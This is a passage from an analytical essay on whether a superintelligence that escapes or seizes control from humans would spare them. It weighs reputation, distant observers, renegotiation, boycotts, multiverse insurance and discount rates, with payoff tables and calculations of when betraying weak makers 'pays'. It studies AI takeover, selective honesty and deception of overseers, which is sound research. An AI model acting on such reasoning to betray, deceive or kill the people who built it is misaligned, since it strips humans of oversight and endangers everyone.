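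He accepts that an AI would spare the rock if enough of its other partners insisted on it. The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how many is enough. Suppose a share *r* of the AI's dealings are with rocks, and the rest are with agents who cooperate only with those who cooperate with rocks. An AI that cooperates with everyone always gets 3 points. One that betrays the rocks gets 5 from each of them and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + 4*r*. Cooperating is better if *r* is less than one half. If a tenth of its dealings are with rocks, the AI averages 3 points by cooperating with them and 1.4 by betraying them.

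Soares measures these shares by wealth, and he expects helpless makers to control about half of what an AI could ever reach. In the running example, humans own most of the Earth, so the AI gains by betraying them unless it expects to trade far more elsewhere with agents who care how it treated humans.

The password argument is convincing when applied to partners who know that they are capable and will stay so. It is weaker if the AI has trouble telling who is capable. A strong agent could pretend to be helpless to see how the AI behaved, as the operators of a simulation might. An AI that could not distinguish real weakness from pretense would be safer keeping its word to everyone. However, it would have years of close contact with humans from which to judge whether their weakness was real.

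### Broken treaties and the reputations of states

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate selective honesty with the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. *If Anyone Builds It* adds the East India Company, which backed the commander Mir Jafar's bid to rule Bengal and soon effectively ruled Bengal itself. It also mentions exceptions. Some Europeans mostly kept their agreements with tribes, and some rulers generously rewarded foreigners who had helped them.

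Some early United States officials feared that the country's treatment of Native Americans would damage its reputation. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, reported in *Deplorable Situation of the Cherokees* (1789) that settlers on the frontier had "entirely disregarded" the Treaty of Hopewell. In a letter of January 1793, *Consideration of Public Opinion and U.S. Reputation in Possible Indian War*, he warned that if war destroyed the tribes, the world and posterity would class the Americans with the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru. Opponents of removing the Cherokee from their land also appealed to the country's reputation. An 1829 protest, which Facing South reprinted in 1982 as *Cherokee Removal, A Voice of Protest*, argued that a nation can recover from a loss of property but that "the loss of character is irreparable". An article in the Cherokee Phoenix, a Cherokee newspaper, predicted that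 the civilised world would condemn removal as it had condemned the partition of Poland.

Foreigners did notice how the United States treated Native Americans. At the peace talks in Ghent in 1814, British negotiators accused the United States of threatening the Indian nations with extinction, but they still made peace with it. In *Colonization and Christianity* (1838), the English writer William Howitt quoted an American promise to protect the tribes' lands and commented that "all the world knows" how the Americans had kept it, implying that they had not.

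It is much harder to find a government that trusted American promises less because the United States broke its word to the tribes. Britain held back a generous trade agreement in the country's early years, but AEI's *The American Revolution and America's Role in the World* explains that this was partly a protest against American breaches of the 1783 peace treaty with Britain itself. In the 1840s, soon after the Cherokee removal, several American states repaid foreign creditors who could not sue them in federal court, which the economist William English attributes to concern for their reputations. So the country could dispossess the tribes and still find it worthwhile to repay lenders. These cases fit selective honesty, but they don't measure how much foreign governments trusted the United States before and after it broke its promises to the tribes.

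Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that an established state has several reputations instead of one. The burden of keeping an agreement varies unpredictably, and a state breaks the agreement when the burden exceeds what the agreement is worth to it. A breach should therefore worry only partners whose agreements face similar pressures and are worth no more to the state than the one it broke. If a state abandons an agreement worth 2 points to it because the burden of compliance has risen to 3, a partner whose agreement is worth 1 point should be alarmed, since the same pressure would end that agreement too, but a partner whose agreement is worth 10 has little to fear.

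Downs and Jones give the example of American troops who tried to land in Haiti on a United Nations mission and turned back when a small Haitian force opposed them. One American policymaker called the retreat a blow to the country's credibility. Downs and Jones reply that German officials did not need reassurance about American protection, because they would never have thought that the United States valued its commitment to Haiti as much as its commitment to Germany. They find it disconcerting that reputation, on this account, protects strong states most and weak ones least.

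An AI that turned on humans once it no longer needed them would have broken an agreement that had become nearly worthless to it. On Downs and Jones's reasoning, a superintelligence with much to trade could infer little from this about how that AI would treat it, while an AI with little to offer could infer a lot. This reasoning does not depend on which AIs can read others' minds, so it is a separate reason to expect the same pattern as in the two-type model.

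Other scholars think a breach has wider effects. Andrew Guzman compares these effects to ripples on a lake, which are largest near the point of impact but spread far. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, replies that a breach in one area can even make a state look more reliable in another. If a newly elected Green government broke a trade agreement that restricted environmental regulation, other states could reasonably expect it to keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. Similarly, observers who saw an AI take human factories to make paperclips might conclude that it was strongly committed to paperclips and would be a dependable partner for anyone who could supply paperclips.

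The wider view has some support. According to a summary of a 2018 book by Mark Crescenzi, reputations for conflict make crises between states worse, and reputations for reliability make later cooperation more likely. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* notes that when a state breaks a security commitment, others may see a threatening lack of restraint as well as an unreliable partner. Concern about restraint seems a more natural response to an AI that has seized a planet than concern about reliability. An observer who was sure the AI would honour a contract might still worry about how much it wanted and how far it would go to get it. But that worry would be about the AI's ambition, and an AI that had bought the planet fairly could be just as ambitious.

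### Reading minds and reading records

Observers look at an agent's past conduct because they usually cannot see how it will decide in future. Two superintelligences that could read each other's workings might not need that evidence, since programs like FairBot can cooperate the first time they meet if each can prove that the other will cooperate.

In the table, a partner with an even chance of being able to check expects fair treatment with a probability of 53 or 95 percent, depending on the AI's record. Suppose the partner can then inspect the AI, and the inspection passes 99 percent of AIs that would treat the partner fairly and 1 percent of those that would not. If the AI passes, the probabilities rise to 99.1 and 99.95 percent, so the record hardly matters. But if the inspection passes half of the AIs that would treat the partner unfairly, the probabilities after a pass are 69 and 98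 percent, and the record matters a great deal.

The progenitor essay objects that strangers who did not know which of them was stronger would not dare to open their minds to each other, and that it would be safer to show a record of treating their makers well. It adds that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, an AI from Earth should suspect that an alien AI escaped its makers' control and is showing it a false mind.

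The essay is probably right about strangers of unknown strength, but AIs might not have to choose between full exposure and none. They could reveal only the part of their workings that governs a particular deal, or start with small exchanges in which neither side could lose much. Rivals on Earth that had studied each other for years would have a better idea of their relative strength. Showing a record of past behavior is safer than revealing a mind only if the other side believes the record, which is doubtful when an AI could fabricate the evidence.

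Another advantage of records is that they cover long periods. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that few adults feel bound by promises they made at four, and argues that humans who wanted to trust a young AI would have to foresee how the superintelligence it became would make decisions. Superintelligences that kept redesigning themselves might face a milder version of this problem, because reading another's mind today would not necessarily reveal what it would be like after a thousand years of changes. If an AI had kept its word to humans through many redesigns, that would be some evidence that it would still do so after the next one.

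Inspecting the AI could also reveal a betrayal. An alien that found Soares's password would presumably find the accompanying rule too, and learn that the AI would deal fairly with the alien only while the alien could read its mind. A confident superintelligence might accept those terms, but one that feared falling behind might prefer a partner without such a rule.

### Why cheap mercy proves little

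A good record is also less informative if it was easy to acquire. Economists and biologists call an act a *costly signal* when it shows that an agent has some quality, because agents without that quality would not find the act worthwhile.

Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 units of resources to an AI that intends to trade fairly for a very long time, but only 2 units to an AI that intends to cheat its first partner, because everyone will avoid the cheat afterwards. If sparing humans takes 5 units, only the fair trader will do it, and observers can safely trust any AI that has. If it takes 1 unit, the cheat will spare humans too, and observers who thought the two types equally likely beforehand will still think so. Similar imitation occurs in models of government debt. In *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018), lenders cannot tell whether a government is unable to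 default or choosing not to, and a government that is free to default imitates one that cannot.

Turchin argues that sparing humanity would take about a millionth of an AI's resources. The difficulty is that the smaller the sacrifice, the more willing the AI should be to make it, but the less it would prove to observers. The progenitor essay makes a similar point by comparing the AI to a philanthropist who gives away a tiny fraction of a fortune for the sake of reputation. It suggests that an AI which treated its makers much more generously would be a more credible partner. In the running case, observers would learn far more about the AI if it left humans in possession of most of the Earth than if it kept them alive on an allowance, but the AI would also give up far more.

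Observers might also consider why the AI had spared humans. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports online experiments in which helping someone without first checking the personal cost was a sign of trustworthiness, though there was mixed evidence that observers trusted such helpers more. An AI that spared humans because it had calculated that aliens might find out would not be that kind of helper. It would have shown only that it behaves well when somebody might be watching. That could satisfy a partner who expected always to be able to watch it, but not one who might someday be as helpless as the humans.

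Killing humans could still be strong evidence that an AI is untrustworthy, even if sparing them is almost no evidence that it can be trusted. Suppose that 99 percent of AIs that would deal fairly with an observer spare their makers, and so do 90 percent of those that would cheat it, because sparing them takes so few resources. An observer who began with even odds would put the chance of fair dealing at 52 percent for an AI that had spared its makers and at 9 percent for one that had killed them. However, these figures assume that AIs that would deal fairly with the observer almost never kill their makers. If most AIs are as selective as Soares expects, many of those that kill their makers would be reliable partners for another superintelligence, which would have little reason to hold the killing against them.

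## Whether observers would punish, and for what

An observer that distrusted an AI for robbing humans might still trade with it, because refusing to trade hurts the refuser too. In the running case, a rival on Earth that stopped dealing with the AI would lose whatever chips or energy it had been buying. The AI could also make a reasonable-sounding argument that the robbery is over, a boycott will not undo it, and both would be richer if they kept trading.

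### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

Game theorists call this *renegotiation*. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) illustrates the problem with a game that two players play twice. Each player picks A, B or C, and the table shows their scores for one round, with the row player's score first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
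| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nobody can punish a move in the last round, so that round needs a pair of moves that neither player would want to change alone. Both playing B is one such pair, and both playing C is another, though it is worse for both players. In the first round they would like to play A and score 4 each, but either could then get 5 by switching to B. They can prevent this by agreeing to play B in the second round if nobody has cheated and C if somebody has. A player who cheats then gains 1 point in the first round but loses 2 in the second.

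If the players can talk between rounds and one has cheated, both would rather play B than carry out the punishment, which would lower the innocent player's score from 3 to 1 as well. Both can predict this, so cheating in the first round carries no penalty and the agreement to play A fails. The best they can do is play B twice, which gives them 6 points each instead of the 7 they could get if they were unable to forgive.

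In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, which has the same title as Ray's notes, Farrell and Maskin (1989) ask which agreements would survive such talks if the game continued indefinitely. They call an agreement *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no position that can arise under it is worse for both players than another that can arise under it. The threat to defect forever after one betrayal fails this test because, in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, carrying it out would leave both players with 1 point a round when they could go back to 3.

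A punishment can pass the test if the innocent player gains from it. Suppose a cheat has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, after which both cooperate again. In that round the cheat scores 0 and the victim scores 5. The victim won't agree to skip this penance, because mutual cooperation would give them only 3. A reasonably patient cheat will accept it, because defecting again would earn 1 point but only postpone the penance. Cheating therefore gains 2 points at once and loses 3 in the next round, so it is not worthwhile if the discount factor is at least two-thirds, compared with one half under the threat of permanent defection.

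Farrell and Maskin show that this kind of penance works well in the prisoner's dilemma but is more limited in other games. If two firms compete on price, they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. To punish a firm with a smaller share, the other firm would have to cut its own price so far that it would rather forgive.

A rival AI could impose something like a penance by continuing to trade but demanding terms much better for itself. The AI that had robbed humans would accept if bad terms were better than no trade. This penalty is credible, but the humans get nothing from it, and a rival that collected it might welcome the next robbery. Farrell and Maskin also consider only two players. If ten rivals each demanded a large discount, one of them could win all the offending AI's business by asking for a slightly smaller one, and this competition might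 bring the terms back to normal.

An observer can refuse more credibly if it loses nothing by refusing. In another of Ray's examples, a lender does not care which of two projects a borrower invests in, but the borrower earns more from one. The lender can credibly threaten to insist on the other one after a default. Similarly, a rival with many equally good suppliers could drop the AI without loss. However, an AI that had just seized most of the world's factories would be hard to replace as a supplier. An observer that feared being cheated could also refuse credibly, though strong observers may have little to fear from an AI that is honest only with the strong.

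### Leaving the boycott to others

Even observers who would all benefit from a boycott might each prefer that others carry it out. Suppose ten rival AIs would each gain 5 points if nobody robbed the weak, but each loses 2 by refusing to trade with a robber. If nine refuse and the tenth trades in secret, the tenth still gains the 5 points and avoids losing the 2. Economists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*. The others could punish the tenth for trading, but they would then face the same temptation to leave that punishment to someone else.

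Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd proposed an answer in 2004. In their model, members of a group first choose whether to contribute to a common project, then have repeated chances to help one another. Anyone who did not contribute starts with a bad reputation, and the others punish them by withholding help. Punishing is in a member's own interest because it saves the resources that helping would have used, and the member keeps a good reputation because everyone regards the refusal as justified.

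Panchanathan and Boyd's answer, that observers can punish by withholding help, works better for favours than for trade. Withholding a favour saves the observer resources, but a trade benefits both sides, so an observer that refuses one loses out. The answer therefore suits distant agents that would otherwise have promoted the AI's goals for nothing in return, and applies much less to rivals on Earth that buy and sell.

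*Human cooperation*, a reply in *Nature*, questioned whether the model had solved the problem. Someone also has to keep track of who deserves help, and later modellers found that agents who leave this work to others can undermine cooperation. One proposed remedy is to give those agents a bad reputation too.

Some human societies punish people who fail to punish offenders. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, studied the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal punishment by peers to get people to join dangerous warfare against other groups. In hypothetical cases she presented, Turkana people wanted to punish those who had failed to sanction an offender, as well as those who had sanctioned someone irresponsibly. AIs could develop similar norms, but the Turkana are protecting a war effort on which their own community depends. A group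 of AIs would have less reason to discipline a member for trading with a robber if the victims were outsiders.

### Punishment across light-years

Distance makes punishment harder still. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about how a civilisation spread over many galaxies could enforce its laws. If one group conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response. Each would probably prefer to stay out of the conflict and strengthen its own defences.

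Ending a trade would also come too late to punish cheating. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run hedonium, which is matter devoted to producing happiness, and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run computer copies of Earl in return. Andy cheats, but Earl runs hedonium for two million years before finding out, and Andy keeps that benefit even if Earl then stops. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to find out. Earl might never find out, because computers running hedonium would probably look much like computers running copies of Earl from a distance.

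Forethought concludes that a civilisation must prevent violations where they happen. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would remain stronger than anyone in the colony the probe founds. The nightwatchman would stop colonists from taking other people's property, destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering, and would prevent any probe from leaving without a copy of itself. People in different star systems could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts. Forethought concedes that a bad rule could become permanent, and that a flaw shared by every nightwatchman would endanger every colony. It would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

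Forethought discusses colonies from Earth, but the same delays would weaken any deterrent from distant aliens. If the AI in the running case robbed humans today, it could use their property for about five million years before any response could arrive from Andromeda. Even if it discounted the future by only one part in a million each year, a loss five million years from now would count for less than one percent of the same loss today.

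The essay's argument is more persuasive about wars than about refusals. A civilisation can turn away a visitor without sending out a fleet, so if the AI eventually arrived wanting something, the civilisation could refuse immediately. That might matter to an extremely patient AI. But most of the useful deterrence would have to come from observers who could act quickly, such as rivals on Earth or the operators of a simulation. Humans could not install a local enforcer once the AI had taken over, and there is no sign that anyone else has installed one here.

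### What the cosmic host might want

Observers able to punish the AI would do so only if they objected to what it had done. Bostrom thinks powerful agents across the cosmos, which he calls the "cosmic host", may share norms that a new superintelligence would have reason to respect. He thinks the host probably exists, because there could be such agents if we live in a simulation, or if the universe is vast or part of a multiverse. Humans could also create a member of the host by building a superintelligence.

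Bostrom suggests two ways these agents might come to share norms. Advanced societies might tend to develop similar values once they had AI advisers and could redesign themselves. Alternatively, agents with different values might coordinate, either by dealing with one another or by predicting one another's choices. Even two enemies might welcome an arbitrator strong enough to end their war.

Some of Bostrom's reasons for respecting these norms are moral. A passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if the passenger is strong enough to shut it. The other reasons are prudential, since the host could affect things that the newcomer cares about. Bostrom expects superintelligences to comply where their reasons are prudential, but says that moral reasons might matter only to those with moral motivations. He also notes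 that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty and could disappear as a civilisation learned more. For example, an AI would lose one such reason if it discovered that it was stronger than anyone it could ever meet.

Bostrom describes a good cosmic citizen as modest, lawful and cooperative, but does not say what the norms are. They might give every civilisation an equal say, or give more weight to older or more powerful ones. He thinks the host would plausibly care more about how cooperative a new AI was than about which goals it had, and that its cooperativeness might depend partly on how easily limited resources would satisfy it. An AI could be very cooperative towards other superintelligences and still take everything from its makers.

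One possibility Bostrom raises would reverse the argument. If the host consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such AIs usually end up with the same goal, he thinks the host might prefer humans to fail at alignment too. Those AIs would have no obvious reason to punish a newcomer for escaping its makers' control as they did.

Soares expects few powerful minds to punish an AI for exploiting humans who cooperate unconditionally. Like Bostrom's norms, this is a guess about minds nobody has met. Whether they would punish probably depends on how many powerful agents still serve the species that created them, since those agents have more reason to sympathise with weak creators. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, though he calls the estimate naive. If he is roughly right, Soares may be too confident that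 few would care.

But agents who care about humans might protect human lives and ignore human property. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi would still give an AI two of the ten planets he offers if it left only some people alive and free, or killed everyone but ran conscious computer copies of them. Soares thinks an AI might scan human brains before killing people, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the scans. Some buyers might give the scanned people a good life, while others might want the scans for reasons humans would hate.

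Such rewards can also encourage a takeover. If benefactors reward only AIs that seize power and then behave well, an AI that never seizes power gets nothing. Matolcsi therefore adds a rule that an AI that could have schemed against humans but instead let them correct its goals should receive at least as much as one that took over and then handed power to a human-aligned AI.

### Observers who want something else

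Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply, the many-gods objection, is that some other god might reward disbelief or punish belief in the wrong god. The same objection applies to observers that an AI cannot identify. The rewards here are finite, however, so their probabilities matter.

Suppose defecting would gain the AI 5 units, and it thinks there is a 2 percent chance that observers would take 1,000 units from a defector. The expected penalty is 20 units, so it should hold back. But suppose it also sees a 1.8 percent chance that observers would give a defector 1,000 units for its ruthlessness. The expected reward is 18 units, which reduces the net penalty to 2. That is less than the 5 units it would gain, so it should defect. Nobody could estimate these probabilities accurately enough to be sure whether the AI should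 defect.

Other observers might want something unrelated, such as corkscrews. Such observers would not make robbing humans more attractive, but the AI might have only limited resources for pleasing strangers, and making corkscrews could be a better use of them. Matolcsi concedes that an AI might think of so many reasons for someone to simulate Earth that it would give up trying to please any of the simulators, though he thinks this is unlikely.

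The objection is weakest for rivals on Earth, who can tell the AI what they will punish. Unknown observers may also be somewhat more likely to favour honesty than dishonesty, because agents with almost any goals have some use for partners who keep agreements but would need a more specific reason to reward those who break them. However, they might care only about honesty towards agents like themselves.

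### Competition for benefactors' spending

Some distant agents might want to help humans, such as people who survived in another branch of the multiverse or aliens whose own AIs turned out well. They could reward the AI on Earth by using resources where they live to make things it wants. Soares doubts that they would devote much to this, because they would have many things besides humans to care about and could create flourishing civilisations more easily in places they already control. Humans might also have to outbid AIs in other doomed worlds. One such AI could offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI on Earth turned one planet into staples.

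In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, says he is not sure he would choose to save humanity in another universe, because recreating Earth in his own would probably be much easier. Matolcsi answers that if everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could supply enough for the plan by giving up their shares. He also considers it inconsistent to warn parents that AI will kill their children and then decline to use a billionth of the universe to save them.

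Greenblatt's version of the plan is mutual insurance. Civilisations that keep control of their AIs would pay other civilisations' uncontrolled AIs to spare their makers. He compares it to a society in which every child has a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. A sensible ten-year-old would promise to give up a millionth of the galaxy if they got it, in exchange for good health insurance if they didn't.

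Soares's summary of the arithmetic assumes that one civilisation in a thousand survives and spends a millionth of its resources on insurance, and that distance, fees and competing offers reduce the value of the payment by another factor of a thousand. Each lost civilisation would then receive about a trillionth of a universe, or about a trillion star systems, since he treats a star system as roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. The table varies the share of civilisations that survive and keeps the other assumptions fixed.

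| Civilisations that survive | Payment for each lost civilisation, in star systems |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) | Far less than one |

The last row comes from Soares's warning that if 75 coin tosses would all have to come up heads to prevent humanity's failure, its closest surviving relatives could hardly buy it a single star, even with everything they owned. Greenblatt and Matolcsi think this is much too pessimistic. Small accidents affect how much work AI safety researchers do, and Greenblatt estimates that even one extra week of Soares's work might reduce the risk by one part in ten trillion, vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares replied that he had not meant the figure as an estimate, and that chance could much more easily lead to survival if the starting point were a few decades earlier.

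Soares's other objections are better. One is that nearly all civilisations like ours might fail for the same reason, just as an insurance pool would fail if all its members were heavy smokers. Greenblatt replies that at least one in a thousand should survive even if alignment is quite hard, and that this would be enough. Soares also doubts that the competent civilisations would join. Once they knew they were competent, they would gain little by insuring civilisations that weren't, and he compares the offer to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. Greenblatt answers that, by the updateless reasoning described earlier, they should honour the agreement they would have wanted before they knew how competent they were. Even if they don't reason that way, they might help out of kindness.

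Soares later conceded to Matolcsi that he had been wrong to imply that only a vanishingly small share of aliens would act out of contractual obligation. He still expects sales to nearby aliens to matter more. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save humans. His "wild guess" was that, if kindness did not already provide enough, insurance would have a 35 percent chance of mattering on his own view of the danger and a 20 percent chance on Soares's.

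Even a well-funded insurance pool might not pay the AI. Soares points out that its members could run simulations of the people who died instead of bargaining with the AI that killed them. That might be good for those people, but an AI that expected this would have no payment to lose by killing them.

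## How large the penalty must be

Sparing humans would use only a tiny part of what a superintelligence could eventually control, so even a faint prospect of punishment or payment might justify it. A promise to share the universe equally would be much harder to enforce. A single inequality covers both cases. Holding back pays if

*D*(*pL* − *qM*) > *c*,

where

- *c* is what the AI gives up by holding back, as a share of everything it could ever control,
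- *p* is the chance of a penalty for defecting, and *L* is the share of its resources the AI would then lose,
- *q* is the chance of a penalty for holding back, and *M* is the share it would then lose, and
- *D*, between 0 and 1, is how much a loss at the time of the penalty matters to the AI compared with the same loss now.

The chance *p* is the product of the probabilities of the first four conditions in the original chain. If each has a one in ten chance, *p* is one in ten thousand. A missed reward counts as a penalty, so *L* includes the ten planets Matolcsi would give an AI for restraint, and *M* includes any reward an admirer of ruthlessness would have given it for defecting. The inequality assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, as it would if it wanted as many paperclips as possible.

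### What the AI would give up

An AI that kept people alive would mainly lose time. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as it could might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for material. To avoid killing everyone, it would have to build shelters and pause while it moved people into them. Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that this would reduce the AI's long-run resources by well under a billionth. He thinks the AI could probably also leave the Earth intact by building more in space, and that this too would use less than a billionth of its resources.

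Astronomy supports these figures. As space expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. Waiting five years would lose the AI about a billionth of it. A careful AI might want to wait anyway. Ord notes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in five billion, and Matolcsi thinks an AI would be wise to make sure it can control its probes before launching them.

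An AI would lose more by waiting if it had to compete with aliens. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light-years away, since a closer one would have reached Earth by now. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million. The loss could be about three times that, because volume depends on the cube of distance. He thinks enough people would give up one part in ten million of their resources to compensate the AI. Given his estimate of the loss, that would be enough only if civilisations that kept control of their AIs were at least a tenth as common as those that didn't.

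Suppose a penalty in either direction would immediately take 1 percent of the AI's resources. Then *L* and *M* are both 0.01 and *D* is 1, so *p* must exceed *q* by more than 100 times *c*.

| What the AI leaves humans | Share it gives up (*c*) | How far *p* must exceed *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Existence as computer copies | One trillionth | One in 10 billion |
| Life in shelters or on an intact Earth | One billionth | One in 10 million |
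| An intact Earth, if aliens are competing for space | Three parts in 100 million | Three in a million |
| Two million galaxies | One ten-thousandth | One in 100 |
| Half the reachable universe | One half | Impossible |

The fourth row uses Ord's count of about 20 billion reachable galaxies. Even a modest penalty could in principle protect a vast human civilisation, if the observers insisted on one.

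For the AI in the running case, *c* depends on how far ahead it looks. Humans own most of the Earth, so an AI that cared only about the next decade would give up most existing wealth by leaving it to them. An AI that expected to reach billions of galaxies would give up almost nothing, as long as it could start expanding from what it already owned.

The chances in the last column are too small for anyone to estimate reliably, and *q* might exceed *p* by just as much, as the many-gods objection suggests. A superintelligence might also rule out false possibilities much more firmly than people can. Soares thinks it could become sure, to within one chance in 10²⁴, that the humans who released it had no way of telling whether it would keep its word. But studying humans alone would not make it that certain whether distant aliens exist, so *p* need not be that small for every observer.

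### When time is short

In the discussion of Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano also estimates that an AI would gain very little by killing humans, between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. But he thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a fight between powerful AIs. The AIs would gain almost nothing in total if they all moved a few days faster, but a few days' lead could decide which of them got the most.

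Rivals on Earth are the observers most likely to notice a betrayal, but they also give the AI a reason to hurry. If a month's delay lowered its chance of winning everything from 50 to 49 percent, *c* would be one hundredth, ten million times Greenblatt's billionth. Even a guaranteed penalty of 1 percent would then not be enough to make the AI wait.

Soares also thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them forever in case they built a second superintelligence. One commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. That seems right for an AI that already controls the solar system, but a weaker one might not be able to spare the guards.

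### If humans want half

In some proposals, humans agree to release an AI in return for half the universe, so *c* is 0.5. An AI that broke this agreement and lost 1 percent of its resources as punishment would still have 99 percent, compared with 50 percent if it had kept the agreement. Even the threat of losing everything would deter the AI only if it thought the punishment more than 50 percent likely.

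Soares gives a similar calculation for a bargain in which humans use their half of the universe to run simulations of the AI. If they gave the AI 1 percent of the universe for its restraint, it would end up with 51 percent, but it could have the whole universe by refusing the bargain.

Agents elsewhere could offer a larger reward than the AI could take for itself, so *L* could in principle be greater than 1. But they would have to give up resources on the same scale as the half they were trying to save, and Matolcsi agrees that his plan could not secure that much.

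### Penalties in the distant future

If an AI discounts the future at a constant yearly rate *r*, a loss *t* years away matters about *D* = e^(−*rt*) times as much as the same loss now. The table gives *D* for three rates.

| Yearly discount rate | Loss in 1 million years | Loss in 200 million years | Loss in 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 82% | 37% |
| One in 100 million | 99% | 14% | 0.005% |
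| One in a million | 37% | Effectively nothing | Effectively nothing |

In Hanson's model, the first meeting with aliens is 200 million to 2 billion years away, so the last two columns apply to an alien audience. At a rate of one in a billion, a delay of a billion years makes little difference, raising the gap between *p* and *q* needed to keep people alive from one in 10 million to about one in 3.7 million. At a rate of one in a million, the same delay makes *D* about 10⁻⁴³⁴, so even the certain loss of everything would not deter the AI.

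An AI with a discount rate of one in a million a year would be very patient by human standards, valuing a million dollars next year at $999,999 today. Yet even if sparing humans took only a billionth of its resources, the certain loss of 1 percent of them would not deter it if that loss were more than about 16 million years away. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the limit would be about 1,600 years.

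A one in a million chance each year that something will destroy the AI, or that its successors will stop pursuing its goals, should make it discount the penalty as heavily as impatience at the same annual rate would. Ord observes that a civilisation spread over many galaxies could survive local disasters, but that its values might drift a long way over billions of years. An AI that could copy its goals without error might avoid this drift.

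Impatience also raises *c*. An AI with a discount rate of one in a million a year loses about 80 billionths of the value of its future by starting a month late, even if no galaxies move out of reach. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons that a slight motive to spare humans might not be enough. He adds that an impatient AI would also gain less from a slow takeover and be more willing to accept a deal from humans beforehand.

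### Small shares and slight preferences

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare people just because they need so little. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, who does not give $77 to everyone who asks, even though $77 is about the same share of his $170 billion fortune.

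The comparison shows that wealth alone does not make people generous, but a rich person might still pay to avoid a small risk. Paying $77 would be worthwhile for Arnault if it removed even a one in 20 million chance of losing 1 percent of his fortune, or $1.7 billion.

The same applies to a star system. By Ord's estimate of 10²¹ to 10²³ reachable stars, one star is a share of the reachable universe ten to a thousand times larger than the 10⁻²⁴ that Soares assumes. An AI could turn a star system into an enormous number of paperclips, which is a reason not to give one away for nothing. The inequality already accounts for that, since one percent of the reachable universe contains at least 10¹⁹ stars that the AI could also turn into paperclips.

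Yudkowsky's objection is stronger if the AI's only motive is slight kindness. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared such an AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper would buy peaches every time rather than spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that liked humans a little and paperclips a lot might likewise use every galaxy, star and planet, including the Earth, for paperclips.

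Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that leads some people to give a fixed share of their wealth to a cause, even after learning that they are far richer than they had thought. Other people compare each purchase with everything else the money could buy, so they may never spend anything on a weak preference. He thinks an AI could plausibly care about existing people in the first way, because humans often do. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

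Another commenter thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would be so insensitive to scale, because that would damage many of its other abilities. Christiano's view is closer to Greenblatt's. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and points out that people spend far more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

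These examples show that minds with many competing motives often make small sacrifices for things they hardly care about. The examples are weaker evidence about an AI that wants as much as possible of one thing. Greenblatt also concedes that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities, even ones that need very few resources, because arranging anything takes effort. An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not care about the ones who exist. Soares expects it would probably replace them with something it liked better.

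### Brain scans instead of living people

If aliens were the only observers the AI feared, it could satisfy them with the brain scans that Soares thinks it might sell them, using fewer resources than it would need to keep people alive. Greenblatt estimates that running computer copies of people would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people physically alive would take up to a billionth. Storing scans without running them would take even less than running the copies.

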